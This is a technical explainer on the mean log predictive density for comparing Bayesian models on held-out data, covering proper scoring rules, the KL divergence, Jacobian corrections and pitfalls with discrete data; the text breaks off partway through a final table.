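# Mean log predictive density: comparing Bayesian models on held-out data over repeated train-test splits

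## What is the mean log predictive density of a Bayesian model?

The mean log predictive density (MLPD) measures how well a Bayesian model predicts. An analyst fits the model to one part of a data set, computes the probability density that the fitted model gives to each observation in the other part, takes the natural logarithm of each density, and averages the results. A higher average means that the model put more density where the held-out observations fell. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the score mainly to choose between models, such as two regressions with different predictors, or between two ways of approximating the same neural network. Gustafsson and Villani (2026), in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers*, call this family of scores "the de facto standard for Bayesian model comparison".

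### Prior, posterior and prediction

A Bayesian model starts from two distributions. The data model, $p(y \mid \theta)$, gives the distribution of an observation $y$ for each value of the parameters $\theta$. The prior, $p(\theta)$, spreads probability over the parameter values before any data come in. Once the analyst has observed data $D = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$, the data model evaluated at those data is a function of $\theta$ alone, and under that reading its name is the likelihood. (Vehtari (2020), in *Cross-validation FAQ*, keeps the two words apart for this reason; much of the literature does not.) Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to get the posterior, the distribution of the parameters given the data:

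$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

*Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015), for example, uses neural networks for regression. The data model is the network's output plus normal noise, the prior on each weight is a normal distribution centred on zero, and the posterior is a joint distribution over all the weights and the noise level.

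A posterior describes parameters, and a forecast has to be about observations. To get from one to the other, the analyst averages the data model over the posterior:

$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

This is the posterior predictive density of a new observation $\tilde y$. Suppose the observations are normal with variance 1 around an unknown mean, and the few data available give a normal posterior for that mean, centred on 0 with variance 3. The predictive distribution is then normal with variance 4: 1 from noise and 3 from uncertainty about the mean. An analyst who plugged in the single best estimate of the mean would predict with variance 1 and be overconfident. The score requires only a predictive density, so it also applies to plug-in forecasts and approximate posteriors. The prior affects the score only through the posterior.

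For a continuous quantity, the probability of any exact value is zero, and a density is probability per unit of $y$. The standard normal distribution has density 0.242 at $y = 1$, so an interval of width 0.1 around 1 has a probability of about 0.024. A density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its peak. Log densities can therefore be positive, while log probabilities are zero or negative (see the *loo glossary* for Stan, a widely used language for fitting Bayesian models). Hernández-Lobato and Adams report both signs for their method, which averages −3.60 on a data set of song release years and +3.73 on one about naval propulsion. The naval targets lie in a very narrow range, with typical errors of 0.006, so the predictive densities are high. The gap therefore does not mean that the method predicts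 ship machinery better. For discrete outcomes the model gives probabilities instead of densities, but the score usually keeps the same name.

### Why the observations have to be new

Fitting moves the posterior towards parameter values that suit the observed data, including its chance patterns, so a model's score on those data is on average higher than its score on new data. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, stress that this happens even when the family of models contains the process that generated the data. The bias would cancel in a comparison if it were the same for every model, but it is generally larger for more flexible models.

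Numbers in the textbook chapter *Cross-validation* show how scoring models on data they have already seen can change their ranking, though the chapter uses them for another purpose. It compares two models of 2,863 measurements of the N400, an electrical response of the brain to words. One model includes the effect of how predictable the word was, and the other omits it. The scores come from leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each observation gets its density from a model fitted to all the others (an approximation avoids the 2,863 refits). The log densities sum to −11,092.9 with the effect and −11,095.2 without it. The same output lists how much each total would rise if the model had also seen the observation it was predicting: 81.4 with the effect and 90.2 without it. Adding these gives totals on already-seen data of −11,011.5 and −11,005.0, so the model without the effect now leads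 by 6.5. On unseen data it trails by 2.2 with a standard error of 2.6, so the models are close to tied, and the 6.5 lead comes entirely from scoring them on data they have already seen.

### The score and what it estimates

For one held-out observation $y^*$, the log score is $\log p(y^* \mid D)$, the natural logarithm of the predictive density at the value that occurred. For $m$ held-out observations, the MLPD is

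$$\text{MLPD} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y^*_i \mid D)$$

where $D$ now contains the training data only. Another test set would give a somewhat different number. The fixed quantity behind it is the expected log predictive density (elpd) for one new observation,

$$\text{elpd} = \int p_t(\tilde y)\, \log p(\tilde y \mid D)\, d\tilde y$$

with $p_t$ the true distribution of the data. Nobody knows $p_t$, or there would be no need for a model. But the held-out observations are draws from it, and so their average log score estimates the integral. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, note that with independent draws and a finite elpd the average converges to the elpd as the test set grows, and that this holds for a misspecified model too, meaning one that cannot equal the true process whatever its parameter values.

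*Cross-validation* checks this on data simulated from a known distribution, Beta(1, 3), which ranges from 0 to 1 and puts more weight near 0. The model predicts with a symmetric Beta(2, 2). The integral is −0.375, and the average log density over 10,000 simulated observations is −0.38. Predicting with Beta(1, 3) itself would give an elpd of 0.43, the highest possible here because the log score is proper.

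Many authors define the elpd as a sum over $n$ new observations, although Gelman and colleagues use the name for a single observation. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) sums over as many new observations as the data set has, so that the result is comparable with the data and on the same scale as the effective number of parameters. The two versions differ by a factor of $n$, so a rule of thumb for one doesn't apply directly to the other. For example, Vehtari's advice to treat a difference below 4 as small refers to sums. In the N400 comparison, which has 2,863 observations, a summed difference of 4 is 0.0014 per observation, and the actual difference of 2.2 between the two models is 0.0008. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual log scores, the standard error is $s\sqrt{n}$ for the sum and $s/\sqrt{n}$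 for the mean.

### Three observations by hand

Let model A predict with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and model B with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The log density of a normal distribution with mean 0 is

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) - \log\sigma - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

which comes to $-0.919 - y^2/2$ for A and $-1.612 - y^2/8$ for B. B starts 0.69 lower, the price of spreading its density twice as wide, and loses less as $y$ moves away from zero. The curves cross at a distance of about 1.36. The held-out values are 0.5, 1 and 4.

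| Held-out value | Density under A | Log score of A | Density under B | Log score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.352 | −1.04 | 0.193 | −1.64 |
| 1 | 0.242 | −1.42 | 0.176 | −1.74 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | −8.92 | 0.027 | −3.61 |
| Mean | | −3.79 | | −2.33 |

B wins by 1.46. Without the third value A would lead, −1.23 to −1.69, so a single surprising observation has decided the ranking.

Scores in natural logarithms are measured in nats, and exponentiating a difference in nats gives a ratio of densities. One nat is a factor of 2.72, and a tenth of a nat is a factor of about 1.11. B's lead of 1.46 nats means that the geometric mean of the densities B gave the held-out values was 4.3 times that of A's. The Stan documentation calls the exponential of the MLPD the geometric mean predictive density, which here is 0.097 for B and 0.022 for A. None of the three observations has a ratio close to 4.3.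 B's density was 0.55 times A's at the first value, 0.73 times at the second and about 200 times at the third. The product of the three ratios is 81, and its cube root is 4.3.

The 81 comes from exponentiating the summed difference, 4.39 nats, so it again matters whether a reported difference is a mean or a sum. A Stan user once asked whether a summed difference of 2 meant that one model described the data about 7 times better (the exponential of 2 is roughly 7). Vehtari (2016), in *Guidance on interpreting loo's elpd*, answered that one could put it that way, but that this ignores the uncertainty in the estimates.

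A model's score is easiest to interpret on its own when the outcomes are discrete. Vehtari describes an analyst whose data had 22 categories and whose log scores were around −461 per observation. Guessing uniformly among the categories scores log(1/22), about −3.1, so the code had to contain an error. After the fix, the scores were about −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.10 for the observed category, compared with 0.045 from guessing.

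### Names for the same score

The MLPD goes by several names. Deshpande and colleagues use "test log-likelihood" for exactly the formula above, and list "predictive log-likelihood" and "test log-predictive" as synonyms. *Beyond Shared Thresholds*, a 2026 paper on modelling attitudes over time, calls it the "mean logarithmic score". Reversing the sign gives the negative log predictive density (NLPD), for which lower is better. Gustafsson and Villani use the log predictive density score (LPDS), a sum over the test observations; for time series, each term conditions one observation on all the earlier ones. Gelman and colleagues note that machine-learning authors often use "mean log predictive density" for the unknown expectation, the elpd, rather than the average that estimates it.

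| Name | Mean or sum | Better |
|---|---|---|
| MLPD, test log-likelihood, mean logarithmic score | mean over held-out observations | higher |
| NLPD | the MLPD with its sign reversed | lower |
| LPDS | sum over test observations | higher |
| elpd_loo (in Stan's software) | sum of leave-one-out log scores over all $n$ observations | higher |
| LOOIC | −2 times elpd_loo | lower |

### The steps of a comparison

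In a typical use of the score, Hernández-Lobato and Adams compared their own method for approximating a neural network's posterior with an older one, variational inference, on ten regression data sets.

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part. They put 90% into training and 10% into testing.
2. Fit both models to the same training part. Any tuning has to happen inside it: for variational inference they tried 30 settings per split, judged them on a fifth of the training data, and then refitted with the best.
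3. Compute the log score of every test observation under each fitted model and average, which gives one MLPD per model.
4. Repeat with a fresh random split. They did so 20 times on eight of the data sets, five times on a larger one, and only once on the largest, with 515,345 observations, which therefore has no standard error.
5. Subtract one model's MLPD from the other's on each split, and test whether the differences could plausibly have a mean of zero.

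Hernández-Lobato and Adams stopped after the fourth step and reported an average and a standard error for each method. On the Boston Housing data, their method scored −2.574 ± 0.089 and variational inference scored −2.903 ± 0.071, a lead of 0.33 nats, or a factor of 1.4 in density. Separate standard errors don't reflect that both methods were tested on the same splits, some easy and some hard. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, finds that such comparisons are often poorly done and emphasizes paired tests, which use the differences between paired scores.

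*Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) shows how much pairing can help. It compares neural networks over 30 random splits, and although it scores them by the share of variance explained instead of log density, the arithmetic is the same. Across splits, the scores of two networks had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95, so the difference between them had a standard deviation of 0.0024 to 0.0029, compared with about 0.0074 for either score alone. For its main comparisons, the paper also enlarges the variance in the t-test, because the splits share most of their observations and so are not independent.

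## Why is the logarithm of the density a fair score?

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a forecaster who knows this must state a probability $q$ for it and will receive a score once the outcome is in. The score is fair if stating 0.7 earns the most on average. The most obvious score fails. It pays the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is $q$ if the event occurs and $1-q$ if it doesn't. On average that comes to

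$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which keeps rising until $q$ reaches 1. The forecaster does best by claiming to be certain.

When an event has probability 0.7 and a model assigns it probability $q$, the log score is $\log q$ if the event occurs and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. Its average is $0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q)$, with slope $0.7/q - 0.3/(1-q)$. The slope is positive below $q = 0.7$ and negative above it, so the average score is highest when the model assigns the true probability.

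| Stated probability | Average raw probability | Average log score | Log score lost against stating 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.54 | −0.632 | 0.022 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.611 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.639 | 0.028 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.765 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ | ∞ |

Whether a score rewards honesty matters even for fitted models, which gain nothing from a high score, because an analyst who picks the highest-scoring of several models is in the forecaster's position. If the score were the raw probability, the analyst would prefer a model that always predicts 1 to a model that has the probability right.

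### Proper and strictly proper scores

Let $S(q, y)$ be the score of a predictive distribution $q$ when the value $y$ occurs. If $y$ comes from the distribution $p$, the expected score is the average of $S(q, y)$ over draws from $p$, written $S(q, p)$. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if

$$S(p, p) \ge S(q, p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

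and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $q = p$. Under a proper score nothing beats reporting the true distribution. Under a strictly proper one, everything else does worse. A score that paid every forecast the same amount would be proper, though useless. Much of the recent literature treats scores as losses and turns the inequality round, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, do.

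The raw score fails for densities too. In Gneiting and Raftery's example, a forecaster believes the outcome is standard normal. Reporting that belief gives an expected density of 0.282 at the outcome. Reporting a uniform distribution between −0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.383, even though the forecaster expects 62% of outcomes to fall outside that interval. The log score gives the uniform forecast an expected score of minus infinity.

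*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows how scoring by the raw density can go wrong in a simulation with five forecasters. Three of them issue correct distributions given what they know, and each knows more than the one before. The other two know as much as the best-informed of these three but get the distribution wrong. The log score correctly ranked the best-informed of the three first, whereas the raw density ranked one of the two mistaken forecasters first.

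### The proof

We can prove that the log score is strictly proper by rewriting the expected score as a constant minus a KL divergence, then showing that a KL divergence is never negative.

Let $p$ be the true density and $q$ the predictive density of a model. The elpd for one new observation is $\int p(y) \log q(y)\, dy$. The true density would itself score $\int p(y) \log p(y)\, dy$. Subtracting gives

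$$\int p(y) \log p(y)\, dy - \int p(y) \log q(y)\, dy = \int p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\, dy = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

so that

$$\text{elpd}(q) = \int p(y) \log p(y)\, dy - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The integral on the right is the negative of the entropy of the data, so it doesn't depend on the model. The entropy measures how unpredictable the data are even to someone who knows their distribution, and the argument assumes that it is finite. The model affects only the KL divergence, so the best model is the one with the smallest divergence.

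To show that the smallest possible value is zero, and that only $q = p$ reaches it:

1. For any positive number $t$, $\log t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. The line $t - 1$ touches the logarithm at 1, and the logarithm bends away beneath it on both sides.
2. Put $t = q(y)/p(y)$ at each $y$ where $p(y)$ is positive, and multiply by $p(y)$. This gives $p(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \le q(y) - p(y)$.
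3. Integrate over all such $y$. The left side becomes $-\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. On the right, $p$ integrates to 1 and $q$ to at most 1, so the right side is at most zero. Hence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 0$.
4. The divergence is zero only if step 1 holds with equality, which requires $q(y) = p(y)$ wherever $p$ is positive, apart from a set of values with no probability.

For discrete outcomes, sums replace the integrals. If the true probability is 0.7 and the reported probability is 0.9, the two terms on the left in step 2 are $0.7\log(0.9/0.7) = 0.176$ and $0.3\log(0.1/0.3) = -0.330$. They are less than 0.2 and −0.2, respectively, which sum to zero. The two terms sum to −0.154, which is the loss in the table with its sign reversed. StatProofBook, an online collection of proofs, derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of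 the average.

The divergence changes when the two distributions swap places, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Reporting a probability of 0.9 when the truth is 0.7 gives a divergence of 0.154, but reporting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 gives 0.116. In a model comparison, the true distribution always comes first, and the average is taken over it.

In the Beta example from *Cross-validation*, the two elpds differ by 0.81 nats, which is the KL divergence of the symmetric forecast from the true distribution.

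### Good, McCarthy, and the general theory

The search for a score that forecasters couldn't game began in weather forecasting. In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. I. J. Good proposed the logarithm in 1952. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy was the first to state the condition of propriety clearly, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy, and the idea at least as far back as Good.

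Their own contribution, which reached a journal in 2007, was a description of all proper scores at once, on very general outcome spaces. It is easiest to see for a single event. Plot the best achievable expected score against the true probability $p$. For the log score this is

$$G(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

a convex curve that starts at 0, falls to −0.693 at $p = 0.5$ and climbs back to 0. A forecaster who states $q$ regardless of the truth has an expected score of $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is a straight line in $p$. The line touches the curve where $p = q$ and lies below it everywhere else, so it is the tangent there. At $p = 0.7$ the curve stands at −0.611 and the tangent drawn at 0.9 stands at −0.765. The KL divergence is the vertical gap between them.

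Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under a mild regularity condition, a score is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex curve in this way. The log score comes from negative entropy, and Brier's score, with its sign reversed, comes from the sum of the squared probabilities. Since many scores are strictly proper, choosing the logarithm in particular needs a further argument.

### Only the density at the observed value counts

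The log score is also local, meaning that it depends on the predictive distribution only through its density at the value that occurred. Two models that assigned the outcome the same density get the same log score, however they spread the rest of their probability.

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, used this property to single out the logarithm. The paper is about designing experiments. Its starting point is that scientists seldom have a clear idea of how useful their results will be, which makes it hard to choose the experiment with the highest expected usefulness. Bernardo therefore treated the scientist's task as reporting a distribution for an unknown quantity, and asked how to score the report. *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, a blog post that borrows the paper's title, gives the conditions: the score must be strictly proper, local, and sufficiently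 smooth as a function of the reported density. The only scores that meet them have the form

$$S(q, y) = a \log q(y) + b(y)$$

with $a$ a positive constant and $b$ any function of the outcome alone. The constant changes the unit, for example from nats to bits. The function $b$ adds the same amount to every model's score on a given observation and so drops out of any comparison.

For discrete outcomes the core of the argument takes a few lines. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, gives a version of it that goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. Let there be at least three possible outcomes, with true probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ and so on, and let the score be $u_i(q_i)$ when outcome $i$ occurs. Now shift a sliver of stated probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1. The expected score gains in proportion to $p_1 u_1'(q_1)$ and loses in proportion to $p_2 u_2'(q_2)$.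 If honest reporting is optimal, the gain and the loss must balance at the true probabilities:

$$p_1 u_1'(p_1) = p_2 u_2'(p_2)$$

This must hold whatever the true probabilities are. If we fix $p_1$ and vary $p_2$, adjusting the third outcome's probability so that the total stays 1, the left side doesn't change, so the right side can't either. So $x\,u_i'(x)$ equals the same constant $a$ for every $x$ and every outcome $i$, which means $u_i(x) = a\log x + b_i$.

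The argument fails with two outcomes, because $p_2$ is then $1 - p_1$ and can't vary independently. Every score is then local, so the Brier score satisfies the conditions too. With three or more outcomes, only the logarithm does. McCutcheon also shows that differentiability need not be assumed in the discrete case.

The theorem's value depends on whether a score should be local. Bernardo held that a scientist's conclusions should be judged by "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value". McCutcheon supports locality with a thought experiment. Someone tosses a coin of uncertain bias and, only if it lands tails, rolls a die of uncertain bias. Amy gives probability 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and another number. Beatrice gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15. The coin lands heads. Under the log score both get log 0.7, or −0.357. Under Brier's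 score, summed over the three outcomes, Amy's penalty is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, so Amy does worse because of her beliefs about a die that nobody rolled.

McCutcheon's other argument is based on Bayes' rule. Evidence supports one model over another to the extent that the first gave it a higher probability, and a score that also depended on the probabilities of outcomes that didn't happen could rank the two models in the opposite order.

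Weather forecasters have often disagreed with Bernardo's position that a score should depend only on the density at the observed value. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecast with most of its probability between 18 and 22 seems better than one with the same density at 20 and the rest of its probability near 0 and 40, yet the log score rates them equally that day. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's position debatable for this reason, and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed scores that also give credit for probability close to the observed value. Over many days the log score distinguishes the two forecasts, because temperatures of 19 and 21 will occur and the second forecast will have given them little density. The objection is therefore stronger when there are few held-out data.

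The uniqueness result also has an exception. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, relax locality so that the score may use the derivatives of the density at the observed value as well as the density itself. Proper scores of this kind exist when the highest derivative is of even order, and none exist when it is of odd order. The simplest uses two derivatives and has the name Hyvärinen score. Written so that higher is better, it is

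$$S(q, y) = -\frac{d^2}{dy^2}\log q(y) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d}{dy}\log q(y)\right)^2$$

For a normal forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals $1/\sigma^2 - y^2/(2\sigma^4)$. If the data are standard normal, the expected score is 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$, 0.22 at $\sigma = 2$ and −4 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so the correct forecast also scores highest on average here.

Multiplying $q$ by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, which disappears when the logarithm is differentiated. A score based on these derivatives therefore works for models whose density is known only up to a constant factor, where the log score would require a difficult integral. Parry and colleagues show that the same holds for all their scores that use derivatives. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) fully describes the scores that use derivatives no higher than the second. *Proper local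 scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2011) treats discrete outcomes, using a neighbourhood of the observed value in place of derivatives. The logarithm remains the only proper score that uses only the density at the outcome.

### What this guarantees in a model comparison

In expectation, no model scores higher than the true distribution. For wrong models the KL identity gives a ranking. If A and B are two models of the same data, the entropy cancels and

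$$\text{elpd}(A) - \text{elpd}(B) = \text{KL}(p \,\|\, B) - \text{KL}(p \,\|\, A)$$

so A has the higher elpd exactly when its predictive distribution is closer to the truth in the KL sense, as Deshpande and colleagues point out. This holds when both models are misspecified, which in practice they nearly always are. Suppose the data are standard normal, one model predicts with a standard deviation of 2 and another with 0.5. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.318 and 0.807. Both are wrong by a factor of two, but the overconfident model does much worse.

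The entropy of the data cancels only when we take the difference between two models' scores on the same data. A single elpd depends on both how good the model is and how predictable the data are, and we don't know how much each contributes. For example, a perfect forecast of an event with probability 0.7 has an average log score of −0.611. An incorrect forecast of 0.7 for an event whose true probability is 0.9 has a higher average, −0.441.

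Divergences add up across independent observations. Bernardo (2005), in *Reference Analysis*, attributes this to the logarithm, the only analytic function that turns products into sums. A model that loses 0.154 nats on one event should lose about 15.4 nats on a hundred such events.

Most models in practice are regressions, which give a different predictive distribution for each value of the predictors. Waghmare and Ziegel state the corresponding theorem, that a strictly proper score averaged over the predictors is best only for the model with the right conditional distribution at almost every predictor value. For the log score, the loss from using a wrong model is the average of the KL divergences at each predictor value, weighted by how often each value occurs, so a model can be badly wrong for a rare kind of case and still score better than another model.

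Models with different predictors can also both be right. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.9 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. A model without the relevant predictor always forecasts 0.7, which is correct given the information it uses, and its mean log score is −0.611. A model with the predictor forecasts 0.9 or 0.5 depending on the day, and its mean log score is −0.509. The difference of 0.102 nats measures how much the predictor improves the forecasts, which is what an analyst wants to know when deciding whether to include it.

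### What it leaves open

All strictly proper scores rank the true distribution first in expectation, but they can rank other models differently. For the earlier event with probability 0.7, the KL divergence from the truth is 0.154 for a model that assigns 0.9 and 0.127 for one that assigns 0.45, so the log score ranks 0.45 higher. The Brier score uses the squared distance from the truth, which is 0.040 for 0.9 and 0.0625 for 0.45, so it ranks 0.9 higher. More data will not remove this difference, because the average scores converge to the expected scores, which rank the models differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) finds similar disagreement among four proper scores for normal forecasts of standard normal data, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) concludes that scoring rules provide no universally acceptable ranking. Waghmare and Ziegel consider this unavoidable,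 and the analyst has to choose a score that suits the purpose. Using the log score means measuring closeness by KL divergence, which heavily penalizes a model when an outcome it considered nearly impossible occurs.

Propriety also holds only on average over endless new data, so a finite test set can rank two forecasts in the wrong order. On a single event, the forecast of 0.9 beats the correct forecast of 0.7 whenever the event occurs, which is 70% of the time. On ten events it wins if at least nine occur, which has a 15% chance. On fifty it needs at least 41, which has a 4% chance. These two forecasts differ a good deal. When two models predict almost the same thing, the expected difference in score is small and the wrong order is much more common. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that the usual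 estimates of uncertainty are also unreliable in that situation.

Scoring a model on its training data is unsafe even though the log score is proper. The proof of propriety takes the forecast as fixed and the outcome as a fresh draw from $p$. On training data, the forecast depends on the outcomes, and the observed frequencies replace $p$ in the argument. Suppose that nine out of ten training events occurred although the true probability is 0.7. The highest possible average log score on those ten events comes from reporting 0.9, the observed frequency and maximum likelihood estimate. A Bayesian model with a uniform prior on the probability predicts 10/12, or 0.83. On its training data it averages −0.343, better than the true probability's −0.441. On new events it averages −0.665, worse than the true probability's −0.611.

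## When can two scores be compared at all?

Two models can be compared by their log scores because the entropy of the data cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It cancels only if both models predict the same held-out values of the same variable, and both give densities or both give probabilities. Ordinary data preparation, such as taking the logarithm of the outcome or rounding it, can break these conditions without any visible sign in the fitted models.

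### Metres and centimetres

A density is probability per unit of $y$, so its value depends on the unit. Suppose a model predicts a person's height with a normal distribution of mean 1.70 m and standard deviation 0.10 m, and the person turns out to be 1.75 m tall. The density there is 3.52 per metre, and the log score is 1.26. The same forecast has a density of 0.0352 per centimetre and a log score of −3.35, which is lower by ln 100, or about 4.61.

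Changing from metres to centimetres lowers the score by the same amount for every observation and every model, so the difference between two models' scores stays the same. A model with a standard deviation of 0.20 m scores 0.66 in metres and −3.95 in centimetres, and trails the first model by 0.60 in both. Percentage differences depend on the units, so they aren't meaningful. The first model's score is 91% better in metres but 15% better in centimetres.

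Two log predictive densities can be compared if they are for the same variable in the same unit, even if the models use distributions of different shapes. For example, Deshpande and colleagues compare a regression with normal noise and one with Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and get −1.420 and −1.389 on the same simulated outcomes. The comparison is sound because both densities are per unit of the same $y$. Maat and Bloem (2026), in *Predicting integers from continuous parameters*, argue that the models must use the same distribution with the same parameterisation, which is stricter than necessary.

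### A model of $y$ against a model of $\log y$

Reaction times, incomes and concentrations are often skewed, and an analyst may want to know whether to model $y$ or its logarithm. The two models then give densities for different variables. If a model predicts $z = g(y)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, its density for $y$ is

$$p_y(y) = p_z(g(y))\, g'(y)$$

The derivative $g'(y)$, also called the Jacobian, measures how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the scale near $y$. For the logarithm, the derivative is $1/y$, so the analyst must subtract $\ln y$ from the model's log score for each held-out observation.

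| Variable the model predicts | Subtract from each log score |
|---|---|
| $y/s$ (outcome divided by a standard deviation $s$) | $\ln s$ |
| $\ln y$ | $\ln y$ |
| $\ln(1+y)$ | $\ln(1+y)$ |
| $\sqrt{y}$ | $\ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln y$ |

Suppose three held-out reaction times $y$ are 300, 400 and 600 milliseconds. Model A predicts $y$ with a normal distribution of mean 400 and standard deviation 100. Model B predicts $\ln y$ with a normal distribution of mean ln 400 and standard deviation 0.25.

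| | MLPD, times in milliseconds | MLPD, times in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −6.36 | 0.55 |
| Model B, no correction | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Model B, minus $\ln y$ | −6.22 | 0.69 |

With the correction, B leads by 0.135 nats in either unit, a factor of 1.14 in density. Without it, B appears to lead by 6.17 nats when times are in milliseconds and to trail by 0.74 nats when they are in seconds, so the ranking depends on the unit.

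It's easy to miss that the derivative has been left out, because it doesn't involve the parameters and so doesn't affect the posterior. *LOO-CV on transformed data* (2019) writes one model in two ways, as a lognormal distribution for $y$ and as a normal distribution for $\ln y$, and shows that the two versions have the same posterior but different leave-one-out scores. However, if the transformation has a parameter of its own, such as a power estimated from the data, the derivative depends on that parameter and has to be included in the fit as well as the score.

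A model of $\ln y$ can't use an observation of zero, and an analyst who drops the zeros for that model alone scores the two models on different test sets.

### Spikes on recorded values

Densities, unlike probabilities, can be arbitrarily large. For continuous data this does no harm, since a model that makes its forecasts too narrow will soon miss an observation. But when outcomes can take only certain values, such as whole numbers, a continuous model can raise its score without limit by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those values, because the observations always fall on the spikes.

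Suppose the outcome is a rating from 1 to 5. An informed model always centres a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 on the correct rating, so its log score is −0.23 on every observation. An uninformed model gives each rating a probability of 0.2, using five narrow normal distributions centred on 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Standard deviation of each spike | Log score of the uninformed model |
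|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.23 |
| 0.01 | 2.08 |
| 0.001 | 4.38 |

The uninformed model ties with the informed one when its spikes are 0.1 wide and beats it when they are any narrower. Each tenfold narrowing adds 2.30 nats to its score, without limit, even though the probability of each rating stays at 0.2. The proof that the log score is strictly proper doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to data that have a true density, and whole-number data have none. Narrowing the spikes of any such forecast raises its score, so no forecast has the highest score.

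The problem came up in a machine-learning contest described in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006). Entrants made probabilistic predictions for several regression and classification tasks, and the organisers scored the quality of those predictions and the accuracy of the point predictions. Deshpande and colleagues recount that the organisers and one team of entrants showed that the test log-likelihood of a continuous forecast of discrete data can be increased without limit by concentrating probability in ever smaller intervals.

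A model can raise its MLPD a lot by putting a narrow spike on a single value that repeats in the held-out data. Suppose 5% of the held-out values are exactly 50, perhaps because the instrument stops there, and the model's density at 50 is 0.04. If the model moves 1% of its probability into a spike at 50 with a standard deviation of one millionth, its log density rises by 11.5 nats at each 50 and falls by 0.01 at each other observation, so its MLPD rises by about 0.57. The two methods that Hernández-Lobato and Adams compared on Boston Housing differed by only 0.33 in MLPD.

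The targets in their song data are release years, which are whole numbers. A well-calibrated normal forecast with a standard deviation of about 9 years would get their score of −3.60. A single normal distribution that wide can't form spikes, so the score is reasonable. But a more flexible model could give each year the same probability as the normal forecast does and concentrate it in a spike with a standard deviation of 0.01 years. It would score +0.09, a gain of 3.69 nats, without forecasting any better. The risk is therefore greater for flexible predictive distributions, such as mixtures of many normals, than for models that predict a single normal for each case. Flexible models can also develop spikes during training if the fitting method maximises the same log density.

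Even a model that forms no spikes can get a misleading score when its forecasts are narrow compared with the gaps between possible values. *worldcup discrete*, a notebook on football results, models the goal difference between two national teams with a normal distribution. It first scores the density at the observed difference, which it says most people would do. It then switches to a model that rounds the normal variable to a whole number, because goal differences are whole numbers.

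### Scoring the rounding interval

The remedy is to ask each model for the probability of the interval that the recorded value stands for. If the recorder rounds to the nearest multiple of $w$, a recorded $y$ means that the underlying value was between $y - w/2$ and $y + w/2$, and the score is

$$\log\left[F(y + w/2) - F(y - w/2)\right]$$

where $F(t)$ is the predictive probability of a value below $t$. Maat and Bloem use this formula with $w = 1$ to turn a normal distribution into a distribution on the integers. The interval has to follow the way the data arose. People usually give their age in completed years, so a recorded age of 40 covers the interval from 40 to 41.

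In the rating example, the informed model gives the correct interval a probability of 0.68 and scores −0.38. The uninformed model scores −1.61 however narrow its spikes are. The choice of score hardly matters for wide forecasts, because the probability of a narrow interval is close to its width times the density. This table gives both scores for a normal forecast centred on the value that occurred, with $w = 1$.

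| Standard deviation | Log density | Log probability of the interval |
|---|---|---|
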